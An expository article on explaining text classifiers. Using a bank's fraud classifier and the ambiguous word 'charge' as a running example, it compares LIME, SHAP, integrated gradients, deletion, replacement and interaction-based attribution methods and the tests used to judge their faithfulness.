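# Explaining Text Classifiers When Words Have Several Meanings

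## Text classifiers, explanations, and why words are difficult features

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, shops to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and banks to find complaints among customer messages. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision by reading those numbers, so researchers have built separate methods to explain its decisions. The usual method scores each word by how far it moved the output towards a label, and software then colours the text by score to make a heat map.

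Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Than Words* that many of these methods started out with tables and images. They fit text less well, partly because words change meaning. For example, an imaginary bank uses a classifier to flag messages that report fraud. Its customers often write "charge", which can mean a payment they don't recognise, a fee, a criminal accusation or the power in a phone battery. If the heat map colours "charge" red, a member of staff learns that the word raised the fraud score, but not whether the model picked up the right sense of the word, or any sense at all.

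### From tokens to a label

The classifier first splits a message into tokens, each a whole word or part of one. It might keep "charge" whole and cut "unauthorised" into two or three pieces. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The table has one entry per token, so at this point "charge" has the same vector in a message about a debit card as in one about a battery.

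The layers that follow add context. In a transformer, the design behind BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models, each layer recomputes the vector at every position by mixing in vectors from other positions, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. This operation is called attention. After several layers, the vector at "charge" contains information from "battery" or "debit card", so the two occurrences no longer have the same vector.

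At the end the network condenses all this into one score per label. For a text $t=(t_1,\dots,t_T)$ and $K$ labels the result is a vector $F(t)$ of $K$ scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(k\mid t)=\frac{e^{F_k(t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{F_j(t)}}$$

The classifier assigns the label with the highest probability. The bank has only two labels, "fraud report" and "other". Below, $f$ is the output being explained, here the probability of "fraud report".

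A word's sense forms in the middle layers of the network, but a heat map assigns its scores to the input tokens. Zafar and colleagues object to token scores partly because they leave out the surrounding context, which the model used extensively.

### Three ways to score a word

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much that part changed the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of whatever the first contains. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction.

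Three methods of computing one dominate the literature on text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the classifier as a sealed box. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many copies of a message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

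Here $z$ is a copy, $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain in it, and $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ is the linear model. The factor $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies count less the further they are from the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short by giving weights to only $K$ words. The weight $w_i$ measures how much the presence of word $i$ changes the score on average across shortened versions of this one message.

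SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the team and the model's output as the winnings. With $N$ the set of features and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

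The value $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the features before it, taken over every possible order of the features.

Suppose the bank's classifier gives the two-word message "unauthorised charge" a fraud score of 0.90, "unauthorised" alone 0.40, "charge" alone 0.20, and an empty message 0.10. Adding "charge" first raises the score by 0.10, and adding it second raises it by 0.50, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.50 for "unauthorised". The two values add up to 0.80, the gap between the scores for the full message and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. But alone, "charge" adds only 0.10 and "unauthorised" only 0.30. The remaining 0.40 is an interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The Shapley formula splits this 0.40 equally between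 the two words. Most of the 0.30 for "charge" therefore comes from its appearing with "unauthorised", which the heat map cannot show.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up scores in this way, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets no credit. The second, consistency, is that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the words, and a text of thirty tokens has over a billion, so in practice software samples a small share of them.

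Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs access to the inside of the network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

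Integrated gradients measures how much of the output's total change between baseline and input accrues along coordinate $i$. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its vector's coordinates. The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls completeness. A plain gradient at the input takes less computation, but the paper uses a simple function to show why it fails. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Integrated gradients gives it the full 1.

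These methods can disagree even on very simple functions. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they frequently disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to methods that compute different quantities under the same name, and recommends checking that they share an output and a baseline before drawing any conclusion from their disagreement. This is good advice, but text has no obvious baseline.

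### Income, pixels and "charge"

We can compare the bank's fraud classifier with two other hypothetical models. One decides loan applications from a table with columns for income, debts and years in the current job. The other labels photographs as cats or dogs.

| | Loan model | Image model | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A named column | A pixel or a patch | A token |
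| Does it mean the same in every case? | Yes | No | Often, but "charge" does not |
| What can stand for "absent"? | An average over other applicants | A black or grey area | A zero vector, or a padding, mask or unknown token |
| How often does it recur? | In every application | Positions recur, contents don't | Most words turn up in few messages |

The "income" column holds income for every applicant, so an analyst can compare one applicant's score of −0.12 for it with the next applicant's score, or plot the model's output against income. The word "charge" can mean different things in different messages to the bank. It means a fee in "Why is there a £12 charge on my statement?", an accusation in "I am contesting a criminal charge and my solicitor needs six months of statements", and the power in a battery in "My phone won't hold a charge, so I can't open your app". None of these messages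 reports fraud. If "charge" gets a score of +0.10 in all three, the model may be ignoring context, or the word may have three different effects that happen to be the same size.

Gholizadeh and Zhou, who work on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, describe the first difficulty in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021). A text is a set of tokens and has no variables, so the seventh token of one message has nothing to do with the seventh token of another. They add that the absence of a word can decide a prediction. A loan application has a cell for every column, but a heat map can only colour the words in a text, so it cannot show the effect of a missing one.

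Representing a missing word is also a problem in the formulas, because all three methods compare a word with its own removal. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, which is a valid input and also looks empty to a person. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros, but they admit that it corresponds to no valid input. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that a vector of zeros could still lie close to a word with a definite meaning. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports an example in which integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern, and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause.

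The main alternative is the mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT meet throughout training, where it covers words they must guess. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) includes a small measurement of how neutral it is. The test fed a model nothing but mask tokens, or nothing but padding tokens (the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length), and recorded the output, which ought to be near zero:

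| Length of the "empty" text | Mask tokens | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

The mask is clearly the better baseline on longer texts, but at ten tokens, about the length of "Why is there a £12 charge on my statement?", neither baseline is neutral. Because the scores of integrated gradients must sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, changing the baseline changes the total that the method divides among the words. Researchers also choose how many steps to take and whether to explain probabilities or raw scores; *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested eight such configurations. The mask doesn't help with GPT-type models, which learn by predicting the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models have no trained baseline, since they never learned to treat zeros or padding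 as missing information.

The number of features also makes text classifiers hard to explain. Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, also from Wells Fargo, trained a classifier to find complaints among Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. A vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of words, and even the most influential ones appear in a very small percentage of messages, so a reviewer may have to go through the top hundred before the list covers a fair share of the data. The kind of curve an analyst would draw for income doesn't work for words either, because a word is either present or absent, which gives only two points.

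Their ranking includes "charges", the bank's problem word. It is among the twenty-odd strongest signs of a complaint in the beauty reviews, but is missing from the equivalent lists for restaurants, for hotels and for all the data together. They consider it a reasonable complaint word, which it surely is if the reviewers meant fees. But the ranking is an average over every review that contains the word, so it would look the same if some reviewers had meant something else.

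### Where the ambiguity comes from

"Charge" is a polysemous word, meaning it has several dictionary senses. Linguists reserve the term for related meanings, but here it also covers unrelated meanings that share a spelling. In the Yelp data that Gholizadeh and Zhou used for an earlier complaint classifier, one angry reviewer had booked a car in for a diagnostic and to "charge the AC", meaning to refill the air conditioning. Pooling that review with the ones about fees gives "charge" a single average score for two meanings. Ambiguity between dictionary senses is the easiest kind to resolve, because the neighbouring words usually show which sense is meant, and a transformer can use those words.

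Negation and idiom are different because a word may keep its ordinary sense while the phrase takes on another. A five-star review in the same data began "I have never had a bad meal or poor service", and the classifier gave it a score of 0.99 for being a bad review. Gholizadeh and Zhou found "not disappointed" among the phrases that contributed most to predictions of a bad review. They think the model had too few examples of such phrases for their joint effect to outweigh the effects of the individual words. Deletion methods are also awkward here because removing "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The bank will see idioms such as "free of charge", where "charge" is part of a phrase meaning there is no fee, and "who is in charge?", which has nothing to do with money.

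Irony changes what a text means without changing its words or phrases. "Lovely, another mystery charge" is a complaint, and "lovely" is the best evidence of that to a reader who catches the tone. Gholizadeh and Zhou list sarcasm, along with negation, as something models like theirs may handle badly. They write that a model needs many examples to learn such cases, though transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from other data, may help. Sometimes no number of examples is enough, because the clue is outside the text, for example in the account history.

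Usage also varies by speaker. An American who "charged a sofa" bought it on credit, while a British customer who "was charged for a sofa" is describing what the shop did. Jalali and colleagues compared their influential words with a standard dictionary of positive and negative terms. The dictionary counted only a handful of the top hundred signs of a satisfied customer as negative, including "bomb". Presumably the reviewers were calling the food "the bomb", so the model was right about these speakers and the dictionary was wrong. A compliance officer who had only the ranked list might well have reported a fault in the model.

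### Is text really the harder case?

Each of the supposed peculiarities of text has a counterpart in other kinds of data. A single pixel means less than any word, because the same position can hold an ear in one photograph and carpet in the next. Sundararajan and colleagues score images pixel by pixel, but a viewer can make sense of the result only where the high scores form a recognisable shape. Ribeiro and colleagues instead score "super-pixels", contiguous patches of similar colour, which they switch off by turning them grey. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) regroups the features of tables, images and texts before summarising a model. It uses ranges for tables ("precipitation of at least 90%"), recurring visual patches for images, and topics for texts, so that "excellent" and "fantastic" count as one feature. Zafar and colleagues score whole sentences. Images even have something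 like irony, in that a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no selection of patches can explain such a model.

Tabular data is also less tidy than the loan model suggests. The common shortcuts for SHAP simulate a missing column by assuming that features are independent, an assumption that Lundberg and Lee state openly. But income and loan size are correlated, so the shortcut will run the model on applicants who earn £15,000 a year and want a £900,000 mortgage, then average the outputs into the explanation of an ordinary case. Features of text can be correlated too. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) describe a news classifier for which a politician's name and the adjectives around it occur together so regularly that an explanation based on correlations cannot establish which of them drives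 the result.

People can read words, so explanations that highlight them have made some classifiers' faults easy to spot. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that "charles" worked as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

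The general claim that text is harder to explain therefore looks too strong, but a narrower one holds. A viewer can see the ear in a patch cut from an image, whereas a highlighted word does not show its sense. The reader supplies one, usually the one that fits the label, and has no reason to notice doing so. "Posting" was easy to recognize as a fault because no sense of the word had anything to do with religion. A fault is harder to see with "charge" in a fraud classifier, because one sense fits perfectly. Explanations of text are also harder to check. Feder and colleagues note that one can test an image model by copying in pixels from another picture, but this relies on the spatial layout of images and is difficult to repeat with sentences. When they wrote in 2021, most systems still could not produce a text that differed in only one concept. Language models have since made this much easier,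 though a person or a program must still check that nothing else changed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map can convince its reader without showing how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this heat map because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights misrepresent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation will mistake that explanation for the model's reasoning.

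Suppose a bank's text classifier processes the message "I never made this charge", and an explanation highlights "charge" in red. A reader might conclude that the model has recognised a disputed payment. The score behind the highlight may accurately measure how much the word raised the model's output, but it doesn't show which meaning of the word the model has picked up. The reader's conclusion is wrong if "charge" raises the output just as much in a message about a flat battery.

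Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness. Researchers usually measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead, as *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) does for legal texts. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops when the words in the explanation are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only those words remain, and should be small. The two measures can disagree. If a message contains both "stolen" and "fraud" and either word is enough for the model's classification, an explanation containing only "stolen" does very well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses cases where two measures of faithfulness rank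 the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also identify, but do not endorse, the assumption behind heat maps that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The words in "unauthorised charge" do not contribute independently, since half of the 0.80 came from the two together.

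## Scoring words by deleting them: "not bad" and input reduction

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, run the classifier again and record how far the output falls. Researchers call this leave-one-out. It works on any model, and for most words the result is easy to interpret, but a single "not" is enough to make it misleading. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews gives these positive scores to a short review and three cut-down versions of it:

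| Text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| The food was not bad | 0.70 |
| The food was bad | 0.05 |
| The food was not | 0.40 |
| The food was | 0.50 |

Deleting "bad" lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.40, so leave-one-out gives "bad" +0.30. Deleting "not" lowers it from 0.70 to 0.05, so "not" gets +0.65, and a heat map would colour both words as positive. The Shapley value instead averages over the two orders in which the words could be added to "The food was". If "bad" is added first, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.05, a change of −0.45. If it is added after "not", the score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, a change of +0.30. The average is −0.075, so "bad" gets a slightly negative value. For "not", the two changes are −0.10 and +0.65, which average +0.275.

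### Why "bad" changes sign

On its own, "bad" moves the score by −0.45 and "not" moves it by −0.10. If the effects simply added up, the full review would score 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.10 = −0.05, which isn't even a possible probability. It actually scores 0.70, and the difference is the interaction between the two words:

$$0.70-0.05-0.40+0.50=0.75$$

Leave-one-out includes the full 0.75 in the scores of both "bad" and "not", so the scores add up to 0.95, although the two words together raised the output by only 0.20. The Shapley value gives each word half of the 0.75, so its scores add up to 0.20. LIME's score for "bad" can be negative or positive, depending on how the texts are weighted. With equal weights on all four texts, it is −0.075, the same as Shapley. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each single deletion and 0.1 for the double deletion, it is +0.15.

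All of these figures are calculated correctly. The +0.30 is how much the score falls if the reviewer cuts "bad" from this sentence. The −0.075 is the word's share of the 0.20. But most people who look at a heat map want to know how the classifier treats "bad", and they need three numbers for that: −0.45 for "bad", −0.10 for "not" and +0.75 for the pair.

### An average over two senses

Analysts who want to know what a word does in general usually average its scores over many texts, as Jalali and colleagues did when they ranked complaint words. Suppose "sick" appears in 100 reviews. In 80 of them somebody fell ill, and the word scores −0.4. In the other 20 it is slang for "excellent" and scores +0.5. The mean is

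$$\frac{80\times(-0.4)+20\times 0.5}{100}=-0.22$$

"Sick" does not score close to −0.22 in any review. The figure understates the word's effect in the first group and has the wrong sign for the second. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.42, which is a fair measure of the effect's strength but doesn't show its direction.

The mean also depends on who writes the reviews, even when the classifier stays the same. If 44 of every 100 uses of "sick" were slang, the mean would be almost exactly zero and the word would drop out of a ranking of influential words, although it would still change the output by at least 0.4 every time.

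Plotting the individual scores is better because it would show two clumps, but it would not show that the clumps are two senses. In "Nobody got sick", "sick" has its ordinary meaning but could easily get a positive leave-one-out score, just as "bad" did next to "not". Somebody has to read the reviews to tell slang from negation.

### Reducing a question to "did"

If word scores show what a prediction depends on, it should be safe to throw away the words with the lowest scores. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tried this and called it input reduction. They define the importance of word $x_i$ by leave-one-out, as the fall in the probability of the predicted label $y$:

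$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

The procedure deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, the researchers estimated importance from gradients, and they report that this picked the same words as actual deletion. They also ran a beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions at each step, to find the shortest text that preserved the prediction.

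They used three datasets. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph, and the procedure shortened only the question. SNLI is a classification task in which a model predicts whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"), and the procedure shortened the second sentence. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture, and the procedure shortened the question. For each task, the researchers also took 200 examples that the model had got right and gave the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another.

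| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The models gave the same answers by construction. Their confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When workers had to choose between a reduced text and a text of the same length with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly on most of the tasks.

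Another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", was about a paragraph that gives the training grounds of two teams. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without it nobody can tell which team the question concerns, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out correctly gave "Broncos" a low score, because the model really was not using the word, and that the fault lay with the model. In longer reductions, leave-one-out on the original text would miss the problem, because the model stops using an essential word only after a few others have been removed.

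The scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted. Interactions between words produce this behaviour. In the restaurant review, deleting "not" changes the score of "bad" from +0.30 to −0.45.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence on real examples but never teaches it to be uncertain about fragments. They fine-tuned the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, and the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Human accuracy on the reduced texts rose for every group in the table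 except SNLI's neutral pairs, where it fell by two points. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such benefit. The method is a sensible way to build a better model, but it can't fix an explanation of the original model's decision, because fine-tuning replaces that model.

The networks in these experiments predate BERT, so the exact lengths are weak evidence about current classifiers. But when the researchers gave the reduced SNLI sentences to a second network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the effect was not specific to one design. They also report similar results for sentiment classification.

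### What deletion does to the words that stay

Deleting a word is supposed to leave everything else as it was, but this fails in two ways. The first is specific to words with several meanings, because deleting one word can change the meaning of another. Suppose a customer tells the bank "The battery charge disappeared overnight, so I missed your call". Without "battery", the message begins "The charge disappeared overnight", which is good English and concerns money. If the fraud score rises from 0.05 to 0.35, leave-one-out gives "battery" −0.30. That number measures the effect of letting "charge" mean a payment, which "battery" had ruled out. A member of staff would probably conclude that the classifier treats talk of batteries as evidence against fraud, which may be wrong.

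The other failure is that deletion produces out-of-distribution inputs, meaning text unlike the training data. "The food was not" stops mid-sentence, and training on complete reviews gives a classifier no particular basis for scoring it 0.40. Yet the leave-one-out score of "bad" depends on that figure. If the fragment had scored 0.75, the score of "bad" would have been −0.05.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) report that their sentiment classifier assigned a 97.9% probability to "It's also, clearly, great fun" being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token cut this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look like evidence of positive sentiment. They argue that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs of any kind, which inflates the scores of unimportant tokens. They also did not use BERT's mask token,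 because it appears only in pre-training and not when the classifier is trained on its task.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds this objection into its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the alterations must be of a kind that appeared in training. Most deletion scores fail the second condition. But that condition doesn't rule out deleting "battery", because "The charge disappeared overnight" is a normal sentence for a bank to receive.

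### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Kim and colleagues replace each word with the words that could plausibly have stood in its place. BERT estimates how likely each candidate $\tilde{x}_i$ is in that position, the classifier scores the text with each candidate in turn, and the method takes the weighted average:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde{x}_i\in V}p(y\mid \tilde{x}_i,x_{-i})\,p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i})$$

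The score of the original word is the difference between the log odds of the original prediction and the log odds of this average. The vocabulary $V$ has more than 30,000 entries, so the method skips any candidate with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less. In the example with the comma, replacing it with "not" lowered the positive probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so this replacement hardly affected the average.

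The method, called input marginalization, did better than blanking words out. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews with sentiment labels for individual words, the average score of words labelled neutral fell from 0.175 to 0.053. The ten highest-scoring tokens in a sentence covered 72% of its positive words, up from 64%. These comparisons assume that the classifier treats each word as the labellers did, so they measure plausibility as much as faithfulness. Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-scoring words one after another and measured how fast the classifier's confidence in its prediction fell. Their method did slightly better on this test too (0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better), but the test and the method both take their replacement words from BERT.

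Replacement also changes what the score measures. Suppose BERT expects "The food was not" to continue with "good" (60%), "great" (20%) or "bad" (20%), and the review classifier gives the three sentences 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. The weighted average is 0.23, so "bad" now scores 0.70 − 0.23 = +0.47 in plain probabilities. That score is a reasonable measure of how much more favourable "not bad" is than what people usually say after "not", but it is further from the effect of the word "bad" than the earlier score was.

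Idioms cause a different problem. In "free of charge", BERT will give "charge" a probability close to 1 as the last word. The average prediction is then almost the same as the original, and "charge" scores close to zero even if the classifier depends on it heavily. Replacement gives the classifier better sentences, but it can still change the sense of a neighbouring word. In the battery message, plausible replacements for "battery" include "service" and "card", both of which make "charge" mean a payment.

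BERT is also a second model with its own biases. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) do without BERT. A language model that writes text already assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they use Bayes' rule to turn these into the probability of a word given the text on both sides. Their score compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be any token. They tested it on eight models but only seven prompts.

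Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, replace whole texts because LIME's shortened copies are often ungrammatical and a three-word message has only eight versions, including the original. Their method, XPROA, uses an autoencoder, a network that turns a text into a vector and back again. XPROA looks for similar texts that the classifier labels differently, generates more texts on the path between those and the original, and fits a simple model to the closest ones on each side of the classifier's decision boundary. The researchers worried that they were explaining one opaque network with another, and their tests showed that the explanations depended strongly on the autoencoder. They therefore added XPROB, which edits real texts using counts of short word sequences, so that a person can follow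 each step. This approach would give the bank proper sentences, but somebody would still have to check which sense of "charge" each one uses.

### Scoring words in groups

The other fix is to score whole phrases as well as single words. In 2018 Murdoch, Liu and Yu proposed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, the networks that most text classifiers used before transformers. It splits the network's internal state into one part from a chosen phrase and another from everything else, so it can score "not bad" as a unit without deleting anything. But someone has to choose the phrase, and the equations are specific to LSTMs.

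Shapley interactions work with any model. They extend the Shapley calculation to give pairs and larger groups their own scores, but the standard versions examine every possible group up to a chosen size. A message of 30 tokens has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of these methods at about 20 features. It uses "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what single-word scores miss, since they credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment.

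SPEX rewrites the classifier's output as a sum with one term for each group of words $T$. If $S$ is the set of words that remain in the text, then

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

For "not" and "bad" there are four coefficients: 0.4125 for the empty group (the mean of the four scores in the table), −0.1375 for "not", 0.0375 for "bad" and 0.1875 for the pair. Apart from the mean, the pair has the largest coefficient, which is a quarter of the 0.75 interaction. A long text has a huge number of coefficients, but Kang and colleagues observe that nearly all of them are close to zero. They choose which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels, and recover the few large coefficients from the classifier's outputs. The method scales to about 1,000 features, but they warn that it can fail when too many coefficients are far from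 zero.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find groups of up to five words in a 100-word text. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the finding that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the same group with one word removed usually has a large one too. This held more than 80% of the time in 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX therefore trains decision trees, which learn such nested patterns well, to imitate the model on masked texts, and then reads the coefficients off the trees. On four datasets, it predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores did.

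A "better" explanation here is one that more accurately predicts the classifier's output on masked text. The masks remove about half the words at random, so a 300-word film review loses about 150. Group scores solve the problem of shared credit, but the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains in full.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) continues this work. In 2025 Sengupta and colleagues applied the technique to figurative language, using Shapley interactions to study how conceptual metaphors affect language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses eight versions of Google's Gemma 3 to compare pair scores with pairs of tokens that people had marked as belonging together. It identifies pairs whose separate scores cancel out as the ones that single-token scores miss.

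For ambiguous words, a group score is a real gain. If the bank finds a large negative interaction between "battery" and "charge", it knows that the classifier does not give "charge" the same effect everywhere. No single-word score could establish that. It is not yet proof that the classifier separates the two senses, because interactions also arise from the way a model converts its scores to probabilities. Suppose "superb" and "delicious" each multiply the odds of a positive label by nine. Starting from 0.50, one of them gives 0.90 and both give 0.99, so their interaction is −0.31, though neither word has any influence on how the model treats the other. On the log-odds scale the interaction is zero. Kang and colleagues use the raw score before the conversion in their sentiment experiments, and the bank should do the same. (The interaction in "not bad" is large and positive on either scale.)

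The SPEX paper acknowledges that examining interactions by hand can be slow, but doing so can help explain a model's errors. In one test, GPT-4o mini was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and it answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a group made up of both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". The SPEX result suggests much more clearly that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

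### Deletion as a test of explanations

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual tests of faithfulness, also delete words. When the model's score falls, it is hard to know whether it fell because the deleted words were important or because the remaining text was damaged. Several papers from 2026 examine how much this matters for decoder-only models, the GPT-type models that generate text from left to right and now do much classification work.

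The most direct evidence comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). It keeps the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest and either deletes the rest or overwrites them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out tokens that would give away the label. It measures how much of the prediction survives, then does the same for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should score about 50%.

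In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so 79% of the difference remains. If other tokens replace the removed words, the score is 0.61 and only 39% remains. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the explanation and the model are the same.

The experiments covered seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, with word scores based on attention weights and on gradients. The gap between deletion and replacement was largest for Llama 3.2 on an inference task similar to SNLI. Its attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, so the explanation would have passed one test and failed the other. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two win rates were within a fraction of a point of each other, at about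 77%. On long film reviews, win rates were usually higher under replacement, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more damage than replacing the same words.

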